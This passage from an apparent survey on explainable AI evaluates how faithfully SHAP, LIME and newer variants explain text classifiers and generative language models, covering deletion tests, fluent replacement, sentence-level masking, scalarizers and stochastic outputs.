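SHAP does well on this test in a recent comparison. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, trained four models of the BERT family on film reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. They ranked the tokens in each text by SHAP and by each model's attention weights, then masked the five highest-ranked tokens.

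| Model | Reviews, SHAP | Reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

The figures are average changes in the model's confidence, in percentage points. SHAP beat attention in all eight comparisons, and also when Firmawan and Darnoto masked only one or three tokens. Reviews in this collection average 231 tokens, so SHAP had picked out a few tokens with a large effect.

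They did not report what happens when the five tokens are chosen at random. This probably matters little for long reviews, since five random tokens out of 231 should rarely change much. It matters more for the tweets, which average 21 tokens. The experiment on ChatGPT detectors shows how misleading the test can be without this baseline. Masking SHAP's top ten words overturned 50.4% of the detectors' correct decisions, and masking LIME's overturned 46.9%. But masking ten random words overturned 51.2%, so the detectors were reacting to the masking itself, regardless of which words were masked.

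A misleading explanation can also pass a deletion test. In the invented "not bad" review, deleting SHAP's top-ranked word, "not", lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1. The explanation therefore passes easily, even though it gives "bad" a misleading score of zero, which the test doesn't check.

Another version of the test checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order, by altering different sets of words and measuring whether the sum of each set's scores tracks the change in output. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, did this for 50 film reviews and a classifier that counts words.

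| Words in the classifier's vocabulary | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | needed over 64 GB of memory |

LIME's correlations are very high, but the classifier was linear, a case Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs already cover. The result confirms the theory but is little evidence about transformers. SHAP's correlation of −0.10 is puzzling, because the exact Shapley values of a linear model follow directly from its coefficients. The cause may be how Cesarini and colleagues set up SHAP or the test.

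### Retraining, human rationales and planted answers

Deletion tests give the model the same kind of strange text that LIME and SHAP use to explain it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, warns that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. The retraining test tries to avoid giving the model unfamiliar text. Researchers remove the top-ranked words from every training text, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. Because the new model was trained on incomplete text, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed words carried information the remaining words couldn't supply.

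A small loss is harder to interpret. Suppose the original model relied on "terrible" in a review that also contains "awful". The new model can learn to use "awful" and do just as well, even though the explanation was right about the original model. Language is full of such repetition, and so are photographs and many tables. If the explanation tends to remove more words from negative reviews, the new model can also learn to predict the label by counting the gaps. The test also takes a lot of computation, because researchers must explain the whole training set and train a new model for every method they compare.

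In a third test, annotators mark the words that justify each label, and a program measures how much the explanation's top words overlap with these human rationales. The overlap measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation can score badly. LIME's useful warning about the newsgroup classifier would have done so, because no annotator would have marked "Posting" as a reason to call a post atheist. Li and colleagues chose datasets with human rationales but did not use the rationales, because their benchmark measures faithfulness.

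Researchers can get a better idea of what the right explanation is by building the input themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues shuffled sentences from human and ChatGPT documents into new documents. If a detector labelled a mixed document as machine-written, the highest-scoring word should have come from a ChatGPT sentence. This held for 69.2% of SHAP's explanations and 54.6% of LIME's, compared with 56.5% for random scores. The test avoids deletions, but it assumes that the detector's label was based on the sentences from the matching source, when the abrupt changes of subject might have affected it instead.

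These tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Across all their models and methods, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between two tests that both remove parts of the input in order of their scores. One of these tests barely correlated with a measure of how closely an explanation matched the average explanation across several models. A claim that SHAP or LIME is faithful on text therefore means little unless it includes the test and the baseline.

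### How readers judge highlighted words

Readers' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, although they are much easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal's students rated LIME highest of the five methods on text, at 4.78 out of 7, but it raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students guessed better after seeing explanations they rated highly. Participants in the study of ChatGPT detectors also rated LIME highest, even though it made their predictions worse.

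Readers can also err by passing over an explanation that does well on an automatic test. Cesarini and colleagues asked 42 people which of four explanations of a film review's label they trusted most. Only two of the 39 valid answers were for LIME, despite its high correlations in the automatic test. Twenty-seven were for a list of words from a logistic regression, a simple model fitted to the whole collection of reviews. That list shows which words matter across all reviews, so it is less informative about the review in question. Some participants said they trusted words "really related to the movie". They seem to have judged whether the words made sense as reasons, which they could do without knowing anything about the classifier.

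With text, there is a particular risk that readers will supply a reason the explanation doesn't give, because a highlighted word already means something to them. Someone who sees "funny" highlighted in a positive review will easily think of a reason for it. A highlighted column such as "capital gain" may take some thought, and the reader may notice sooner that the explanation gives no reason.

Explanations can help when the reader's guess about a word matches the model's behaviour. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and −0.23 to "sucks". An altered version of the sentence kept "funny moment" and changed "sucks" to "bothers", so a student could infer that the rating would stay positive, and it did. Among students who saw LIME or the prototype explanation,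 correct answers rose from three of six to five of six.

### Labels that readers cannot read

In some languages, the words in a SHAP or LIME chart may be unreadable. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The scores were correct, but Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, put the letters in the wrong order. It also failed to join letters in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, where a letter's shape depends on its neighbours.

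To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had a text-recognition program read them back. They scored each reading by its character error rate, which is the number of corrections needed to recover the word, divided by the word's length. Zero means a perfect reading, and a value near one means that almost no characters were read correctly. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, changed how the library handles text, so they tested versions from before and after it. They also tested a common workaround, in which the programmer joins and reorders the letters before passing them to the library.

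| Language | Default, old version | Workaround, old version | Default, new version | Workaround, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version fixes the default labels but breaks charts that use the workaround, because it reorders letters that the programmer has already reordered. It gives no error message, so a team that can't read the language might not notice. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the recognition program, which also made errors on correctly drawn words in those languages. Zia and Malik's own package, SHAP-RTL, draws the labels correctly under both versions, but it inserts them as pictures that screen readers can't read. The charts still run from left to right.

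The study tested no human readers, so it doesn't show how much the corrected charts improve understanding. But nobody can use a score without knowing which word it belongs to. The same fault would affect a table with Arabic column names, though an analyst can rename the few columns once. In text, the labels are the document's own words, so they change with every document.

Drawing the script correctly also isn't enough when a model's tokens are pieces of words. Zia and Malik note that a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no valid form on its own. They avoided the problem by using simple classifiers that work with whole words. For a transformer, developers would have to combine the pieces' scores into one score per word before drawing the chart.

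## Replacing words fluently or removing larger units

Researchers have tried two main ways to stop LIME and SHAP from sending broken text to a classifier. One is to replace the removed words with others that fit, and the other is to remove phrases or whole sentences so that the rest still reads normally.

### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Replacing an unimportant token with a blank can make the token look important. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier of film reviews gave this sentence a 97.9% probability of being positive. When a padding symbol replaced the second comma, the probability fell to 89.0%, although the comma does not indicate whether the writer liked the film.

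Their method, input marginalization, puts each plausible word in the gap and averages the classifier's outputs. If x₋ᵢ is the text with a gap at position i, the output without token i is

f(x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ + w),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, x₋ᵢ + w is the text with w in the gap, and p(w | x₋ᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives w in that position. The token's score is the difference in log-odds between the original output and this average, with logarithms to base 2.

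BERT assigns a probability of 0.009 to "a" and 0.002 to "not" as replacements for the comma. Choosing "not" cuts the classifier's output to 45.7%, but because "not" is so unlikely, it lowers the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the remaining substitutes leave the output unchanged, the comma scores about 0.07, compared with 2.5 when the padding symbol replaces it.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so averaging over every possible substitute would take 30,522 queries per position. Kim and colleagues skip substitutes with a probability below 0.00001. This leaves 791 per position on average and hardly changes the scores, but a 20-word sentence still needs almost 16,000 queries, about three times LIME's default.

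The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the substitutes. In one comparison, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" 0.631 as reasons for calling a review positive. After Kim and colleagues trained that model, BERT, further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. The new scores look more sensible, but they changed only because BERT did, while the classifier being explained stayed the same.

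### Predictable words

Pham and colleagues show that input marginalization handles predictable words badly, because the most likely substitute is usually the word itself. In a film review's phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the original text gets 97.9% of the weight in the average. Even if every other substitute reversed the classifier's answer, the average could differ from the original output by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

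The objection is a little weaker on the log-odds scale, where a small fall from near-certainty produces a large score. A drop from 99.99% to 97.9% would give "stepping" a score of 7.7. But when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, the scores for "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero each time. Across film reviews, input marginalization did respond to the classifier, but less than simply deleting each word did. Randomizing the layer changed the sign of 62% of the scores from input marginalization, compared with 71% of those from deletion.

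A whole phrase can disappear from the explanation in this way. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT can predict each of the words "hot", "air" and "balloons" almost perfectly from the other two. All three therefore score near zero, even when the classifier has to compare the sentence with one about people preparing cars for racing. The phrase as a whole adds a great deal, although a low score for "air" alone is defensible because it adds nothing once the reader has seen "hot" and "balloons". Kim and colleagues' formula can remove several words together, but with ten candidates for each gap, a three-word phrase needs 1,000 texts.

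### Tests that favour their own kind of removal

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's suggestions, up to a fifth of the text, and recording how fast the classifier's confidence fell. It did better than inserting a padding symbol or an "unknown word" symbol, but they did not compare it with plain deletion. Pham and colleagues added that comparison and ran the test twice, first replacing the top-ranked words and then deleting them. The figures below show the confidence that remains, so lower is better.

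| Data | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deleting one word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method outperforms the others on the test that removes words the same way it does. This is partly by construction. A method that deletes one word at a time ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other ranking can beat it on the first step of a deletion test. A published win on such a test is weak evidence for the method unless it also wins when the test removes words differently.

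Input marginalization had no advantage in other tests. When Pham and colleagues retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, plain deletion did slightly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. On long passages with questions, input marginalization found 6% of the words that people had marked as important, while deletion found 29%. A likely reason is that removing a single word does little damage, judging by the small accuracy losses reported earlier, so a fluent substitute has little to repair.

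LIME removes about half the words at once, which leaves more gaps to fill. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's masked texts with BERT's top predictions and repeated the retraining test on film reviews, removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in three ways. The fluent version beat ordinary LIME in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points of accuracy. It did better even when the test deleted words, which should have favoured ordinary LIME. But its top words matched human annotations slightly less well than ordinary LIME's did, so replacement seems to make LIME more faithful but not more plausible.

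The improvement is perhaps surprising, because BERT's best guess is sometimes the original word. The mask then marks the word as removed when it is still in the text, which should make the scores less accurate. Forbidding the original word would avoid this, but where only that word fits, the replacement would be implausible.

### One mask, one generated text

LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues proposed in January 2026, uses a large language model to fill the gaps. The model writes one text for each mask. It must copy the kept words exactly and may write only in the gaps. The remaining steps are much the same as in LIME, but each explanation uses 20 texts instead of 5,000.

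Half of the texts should keep the predicted label and half should change it. Suppose a classifier calls "The acting is wonderful" positive and the mask removes "wonderful". The language model might write "The acting is superb" if instructed to keep the label, or "The acting is wooden" if instructed to change it. When changing the label, the method preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them. Otherwise, the language model might replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the label unchanged.

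Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 50 texts each from SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (social media posts that may be hateful or offensive), and CoLA (sentences that are grammatically acceptable or unacceptable). They used ROC-AUC to compare the word scores with human rationales, the words people had marked. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5.

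| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe, which paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%, but these percentages are misleading because LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are far below the 0.5 that a random ranking would get. To score as low as 0.255 on CoLA, LIME's rankings must contain real information about the classifier. Reversing its rankings would give scores of 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's.

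One possible cause is that LIME was explaining the wrong class. Its package explains the class numbered 1 unless the user chooses another. In CoLA, that class is "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences, so the words responsible for the error would have received negative scores. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive" and half of the reviews were negative, which would leave the average close to 0.5. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, while the package's default for text is 25. At a width of 0.75, a 20-word text with one word missing would have a weight of about 0.003.

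SHAP's partition explainer is a more useful comparison, and LIME-LLM beat it by 0.15 on SST-2, 0.11 on HateXplain and 0.05 on CoLA. On a second measure, which depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are right, SHAP scored higher on SST-2 (0.455 against 0.425) and LIME-LLM did on the other two. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that fluent rewriting often changes a whole phrase, which spreads the credit over several words when annotators had marked only one.

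### What the generator brings with it

Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the difference matters in this test. The test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, where human reasons and the classifier's reasons are most likely to coincide. Mihaila and colleagues adjusted the prompt on training examples with rationales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of those rationales and also filled the gaps in the main experiment. According to their appendix, the SST-2 and CoLA annotators checked rationales that a language model had drafted. LIME-LLM's advantage could therefore come partly from a shared idea of which words ought to matter.

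A more basic problem is that a word's score depends on whether the language model was told to keep or change the label, as well as on the classifier. If "wonderful" is masked in "The acting is wonderful", a model told to keep the label might write "superb", which makes "wonderful" look unimportant. A model told to change the label might fill the same mask with "wooden", which makes "wonderful" look decisive.

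The classifier still affects the explanation, because a word gets no credit if replacing it doesn't change the output. The greater danger is that the method misses a word nobody expects to matter. The newsgroup classifier described at the start relied on "Posting" in the message header. A language model told to turn an atheist's post into a Christian's would probably rewrite the religious arguments and leave the header alone. The output might not change, and with so few texts the explanation might never show that "Posting" was the reason.

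Twenty texts are also a small sample for a regression. A 20-word sentence has 20 weights and a constant to estimate, so the result depends heavily on the penalty and on which masks are used. The scores also depend on the generator, even when the classifier and texts are the same. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered the SST-2 score from 0.681 to 0.578, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.682. On CoLA, Gemini scored the lowest of the three, at 0.544.

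*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The model writes new versions of the whole text, which can include words not in the original, and the procedure ensures that the versions cover every class. LLiMe also returns a set of edits that would change the classifier's decision, which neither LIME nor SHAP can offer. Someone whose complaint has gone to the wrong department may find such an edit more useful than a list of scores.

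But a paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so it's hard to tell from a regression which change moved the output. Mihaila and colleagues blame this for LLiMe's low scores in their test. They count its 0.391 on CoLA as a success compared with LIME, though it is also below chance. The HateXplain score is even less informative, because LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of those posts. Safety filters probably blocked the paraphrases. LLiMe also took 11 hours for the 150 texts, while LIME-LLM with Claude took 58 minutes.

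Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, object to all neural generators because they explain one opaque model with another. They tested an earlier method with two generators that had the same network structure but different training objectives. The explanation's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.57 with one generator and 0.33 with the other. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", the worse generator produced unrelated texts such as "where s roy with the rest?"

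Their alternative, XPROB, uses no neural network to generate text. It takes real reviews with the opposite label and inserts words from the original review, one at a time. It places each word according to how often that word follows or precedes its new neighbours in 20,000 other reviews. Anyone can trace why the program made a particular edit. Changing the words that XPROB identified lowered one product-review classifier's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.34 for LIME. But the test was easier for XPROB because it could also suggest new words that oppose the original label, while LIME could only identify words to remove.

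Transparent editing doesn't guarantee fluent text either. XPROB's edits include "the were very excellent desserts" and "were the very bland: desserts". Word-pair counts only show how well a word fits with its immediate neighbours. The tests also used short reviews, where a bad edit affects much of the text.

### Removing whole sentences

Deleting a complete sentence leaves the grammar of the others intact and needs no generator. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) compared this with deleting the same number of scattered words, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Deleting sentences moved BERT's internal representations of the passages by a distance of 4.1, while deleting scattered words moved them by 8.6.

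They then trained a program to tell altered passages from originals using these representations. It could often detect the removal of five words, but for most language models it did little better than guessing when one sentence was removed. With RoBERTa's representations, however, it still detected many of the missing sentences.

Masking sentences instead of words also sharply reduces the number of possible masks. The passages average 137.7 words but only 5.1 sentences, which means about 34 subsets of sentences and 2.8 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words. Twenty queries cover 58% of the sentence subsets and practically none of the word subsets. Because a program can try nearly every combination of sentences, much of the sampling noise described earlier disappears.

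GUTEK, a method from Rychener and colleagues, removes whole sentences from copies of the text, first one per copy and then more, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. They tested it on a task where a model judges whether a passage can answer a question, so the sentence that contains the answer should get the highest score. With ten queries to the model, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 for finding that sentence. LIME, whose word scores they added up for each sentence, scored 37.7 with ten queries and 58.0 with 100.

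This is a large gain, but the test suits GUTEK because the right answer is always a sentence and LIME gets fewer queries than its usual 5,000. Rychener and colleagues report that LIME still did worse with 1,000 queries on part of the data, so the small sample doesn't explain the whole gain. The experiment can't show how much of the rest comes from more natural text and how much from having only five scores to estimate.

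Scoring whole sentences can also preserve context that is lost when scoring single words. In one negative film review, LIME highlighted "worst", while GUTEK highlighted a sentence that calls a character "one of the worst villains". The sentence shows that the complaint was about the villain rather than, say, the plot. Negation usually falls within one sentence, so a sentence score covers "not bad" without a separate interaction score.

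Scoring whole sentences gives a less detailed explanation than scoring words. If a sentence praises the acting and criticizes the script, one score can't show which part the classifier used. A sentence-level explanation of the newsgroup classifier might point to the message header without revealing that "Posting" was the problem. Removing a sentence can also leave "he" without a person to refer to, or "however" with nothing to contradict. Irony may depend on two sentences together, as in "What a wonderful hotel. We left after an hour." Rychener and colleagues suggest using words as the unit for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for long documents whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

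### From sentences to phrases

Scoring sentences first and then dividing only the important ones can recover some of the detail. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework called MExGen that does this. A parser, which works out which words depend on which, divides a chosen sentence into phrases up to a maximum length and rejoins some of the very short ones. The user can also divide sentences into single words or leave them whole.

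MExGen's version of LIME limits queries to a set number per part, for instance ten. At that rate, scoring the sentences in a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each takes 200 queries. If the program then divides two of the sentences into words, it has 18 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes another 580 queries. Scoring all 400 words from the start would take 4,000. However, if a sentence containing a decisive word scores low in the first round, that word never gets its own score.

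This version also removes only a few parts at a time, so the altered texts stay close to the original. On summaries and answers to questions, removing the parts it ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by SHAP's partition explainer. The difference was large for one small summarizer (14.7 against 10.7 on news articles) and slight for a larger model (21.3 against 20.0). The two methods chose and scored parts differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using larger units.

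Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between scores for sentences alone and scores for a mixture of sentences and smaller parts. Sentence scores may therefore be enough for many readers, although the researchers measured only what people preferred, not what they learned about the model.

### Keeping words but limiting the combinations

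Removing whole sentences doesn't help explain a one-sentence text, since the only possible deletion is the whole text. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) still scores every word but uses grammar to limit which words can be missing together. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. When SyntaxShap measures what a word adds, the words already present must be all those in the upper levels of the tree, plus any selection from the next level.

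In the syntax tree for "The drug did not cause harm", the top word is "cause". "Drug", "did", "not" and "harm" are on the second level, and "The" is on the third. An exact Shapley calculation for "not" uses all 32 subsets of the other five words. SyntaxShap uses nine, including "cause", "cause harm" and "drug did cause harm". It avoids combinations such as "The did harm", but many of its texts are still fragments. Most readers would want to see the effect of adding "not" to the complete sentence "The drug did cause harm", but SyntaxShap never makes that comparison because "The" is lower in the tree than "not".

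The scores no longer add up to the model's output either, because Amara and colleagues drop that condition. They argue that it doesn't guarantee a good choice of important words.

The SyntaxShap paper tested its method on language models that predict the next word of a sentence. The test kept the top-ranked half of the words, hid the rest, and measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words fell, so a smaller fall meant a better ranking. On a set of short sentences with and without negation, the fall for Mistral 7B was 0.50 with SyntaxShap, 0.58 with LIME, 0.60 with SHAP's partition explainer and 0.57 with a random ranking. On GPT-2, however, removing one word at a time gave better rankings than SyntaxShap on all three datasets. Using grammar to choose the word combinations helped with one model and not the other, so better-formed combinations don't reliably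 produce a more faithful explanation.

SyntaxShap also inherits the parser's mistakes. Amara and colleagues recommend it only for straightforward English sentences, and splitting a longer text into separate trees loses the links between sentences.

Methods like SyntaxShap are hard to judge by intuition. Amara and colleagues collected 22 cases in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, such as "A father is not a father", where the model supplied the last word. SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They conclude that a faithful explanation need not match human expectations. They may be right, since "not" could have changed the probabilities without changing the model's first choice. But SyntaxShap may also give higher scores to words near the top of the tree, where "not" usually sits, and these 22 sentences don't show which reason accounts for the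 ranking.

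## Explaining text that a language model generates

A classifier returns a probability, and LIME and SHAP explain that number. A language model returns text, so someone must turn the text into a number before applying either method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that does this a scalarizer. The choice of scalarizer can determine which words look important.

### Choosing the number to explain

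Developers mostly use one of three numbers.

- The probability of the original answer. The developer removes part of the prompt and checks how likely the model now is to produce the same answer, often by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Many hosted models don't reveal these probabilities.
- Similarity to the original answer. The model answers the shortened prompt, and a program measures how much the new answer resembles the old one. This needs only the text.
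- A judge's score. A second language model grades the new answer, for instance for correctness. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, describe this approach for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search engine.

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Briefly, is a tomato botanically a fruit?" and answers "A tomato is a fruit." The table shows how the answer might change when the prompt is missing one word. The answers, probabilities and judge's scores are invented, and the similarity is the cosine between the two answers' word counts.

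| Word removed | New answer | Probability of the original answer | Similarity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "A tomato is a fruit." | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| "botanically" | "A tomato is a vegetable." | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0 |
| "Briefly" | "Yes. Botanists class tomatoes as fruits because they hold seeds." | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

"Briefly" matters far more than "botanically" when measured by similarity, because the longer answer shares no words with the original. Only "botanically" matters when measured by the judge's score. "Botanically" matters slightly more when measured by probability, but the probability falls sharply in both cases because it applies to only one exact wording. All three explanations can be correct because they measure different effects, but readers can't interpret the scores without knowing which measure was used.

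Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several scalarizers on summaries and on answers to questions. Rankings based on log probability clearly differed from those based on similarity. The log-probability rankings also held up well whichever scalarizer was used to test them, so the researchers recommend log probability when it is available. However, practitioners in their user study more often judged explanations based on BERTScore, a similarity measure, to be faithful. The participants only looked at the explanations, so their judgments are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

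Another option is to explain each token of the answer separately, as SHAP's partition explainer does. For a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer, this produces 5,000 scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, also defines a separate calculation for each token but tests only one-token answers, such as "yes" or "no". Longer answers would require experiments on how the model selects words and how to combine scores across answers of different lengths.

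### How TokenSHAP samples a prompt

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores each token of a prompt by similarity.

1. Record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make n shorter prompts, each lacking one token.
3. Add a random sample of other combinations of tokens.
4. Get an answer to every prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer, using word counts that give less weight to common words.
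5. For each token, take the average similarity of the answers to prompts that contain it, and subtract the average for prompts that don't.
6. Rescale the scores so that users can compare prompts.

Including every single-token removal keeps the estimates fairly stable when the random sample is small. But if the sample contains nothing else, the method reduces to removing one word at a time. Let sᵢ be the similarity after removing token i, and T the sum of all these similarities. Token i is missing from one prompt and present in the other n − 1, so its score before rescaling is

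(T − sᵢ) / (n − 1) − sᵢ.

The score falls as sᵢ rises, so it gives the same ranking as simply measuring the damage from removing each token. The scores add up to zero for any model and any prompt, whereas Shapley values add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. Even a sample of every combination would not generally produce Shapley values, because step 5 weights all combinations equally, while the Shapley formula weights them by size.

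To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. On average, the original words scored higher by 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words directly, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores contain no information about the prompt, so the 0.017 difference must come from chance or from the design of the test, and TokenSHAP's difference is only about twice as large. An inserted word can also change the answer, in which case it should score high.

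Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, avoided that second problem by inserting only material that left the model's output unchanged. Their method, FeatureSHAP, scores meaningful parts of a request for code, such as the task description or a constraint, instead of tokens. It gave the irrelevant material negligible scores and separated it from the rest better than random scores or a language model's ratings did. This test is better, although material that has no effect on the full prompt could still have an effect when other parts are missing.

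### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. But Shapley's theorem assumes that each combination of parts has one fixed value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which of the Shapley guarantees still hold without that assumption for four implementations. The last column of the table uses their formulas to show how much computation each implementation needs for a prompt with ten parts.

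| Implementation | Scores add up to the change in output | Equal effects get equal scores | No effect gets a zero | Model calls for ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation, new answer for every comparison | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Full calculation, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three parts | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Removing one part at a time | no | yes | yes | 11 |

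The scores in the first row don't add up because the calculation uses each combination several times, sometimes adding its value and sometimes subtracting it. With two parts, A and B, the calculation adds half the value of A alone to A's score and subtracts half from B's. If the model's first answer to A alone has a similarity of 0.9 and its second has 0.7, the two halves don't cancel, and the total is off by 0.1.

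The other two guarantees hold in that row, but they apply only if the measured effects are equal, or zero, in every comparison. A word that doesn't influence the model will rarely show an effect of exactly zero each time, because the model's answers vary anyway. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these guarantees as conditional on what someone observes.

Storing the first answer to each combination restores all three guarantees and reduces the number of calls to the model. But the scores apply only to that set of recorded answers, and another run could record different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. They also consider averaging several answers to each combination. This reduces the noise, but the scores still don't add up if the calculation draws new answers each time. A developer could combine the two methods by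 storing the average and reusing it. With ten parts and ten answers per combination, this takes 10,240 calls, the same number as the full calculation without storage.

The sliding window reduces the number of model calls by varying only a few neighbouring parts at a time and leaving the rest in place. Suppose a prompt has three parts and the model gives its original answer only when the first two are both present, so those two matter equally. With a window of two, part one scores 0.5. Part two scores 0.5 in the first window and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.75. The scores add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

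Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1-mini with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, treating each symptom as one part. Scores from stored answers stayed closest to the full calculation, and scores from removing one symptom at a time varied the most. The sliding window fell in between, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. But the full calculation is an imperfect standard, because its scores also change with each new set of answers.

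### Whether Shapley values suit open-ended answers

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that Shapley values are theoretically well founded for language models, especially for open-ended text. They argue that attribution methods came from tasks such as predicting from tables and need a standard output format or a known correct answer.

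llmSHAP partly answers this objection. Once a developer has chosen a scalarizer and stored one value for each combination, the theorem applies as it would to a table. But the theorem holds equally well for word overlap, a judge's grade or the length of the answer, so it can't show that any of these is the right thing to measure. In the tomato example, exact Shapley values for similarity would still be misleading to someone who wanted to know why the model called a tomato a fruit. Both papers are therefore right about different steps: the theory for dividing up a number is sound, but it doesn't cover the choice of number.

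Chen and Guo are more confident and call baseline Shapley values reliable for language models that process text. However, in their financial applications the model already outputs a number, such as a measure of risk, so the difficulty of explaining generated text hardly arises.

Rauba and colleagues propose comparing sets of answers instead. Their method replaces a word in the prompt with near-synonyms, which usually leaves the sentence intact. It collects many answers to the original and altered prompts, converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance. This accounts for the model's randomness and can detect when a change makes the answers more varied, even if the average answer stays the same.

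However, the method measures the effect of replacing a word, which is narrower than the word's importance. Changing "botanically" to "scientifically" might have no effect on the answer about tomatoes, even if deleting the word would reverse it. In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign the model is stable, but a test with too few answers can also miss a real effect. The rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14, which could reflect differences between the models or noise in the method.

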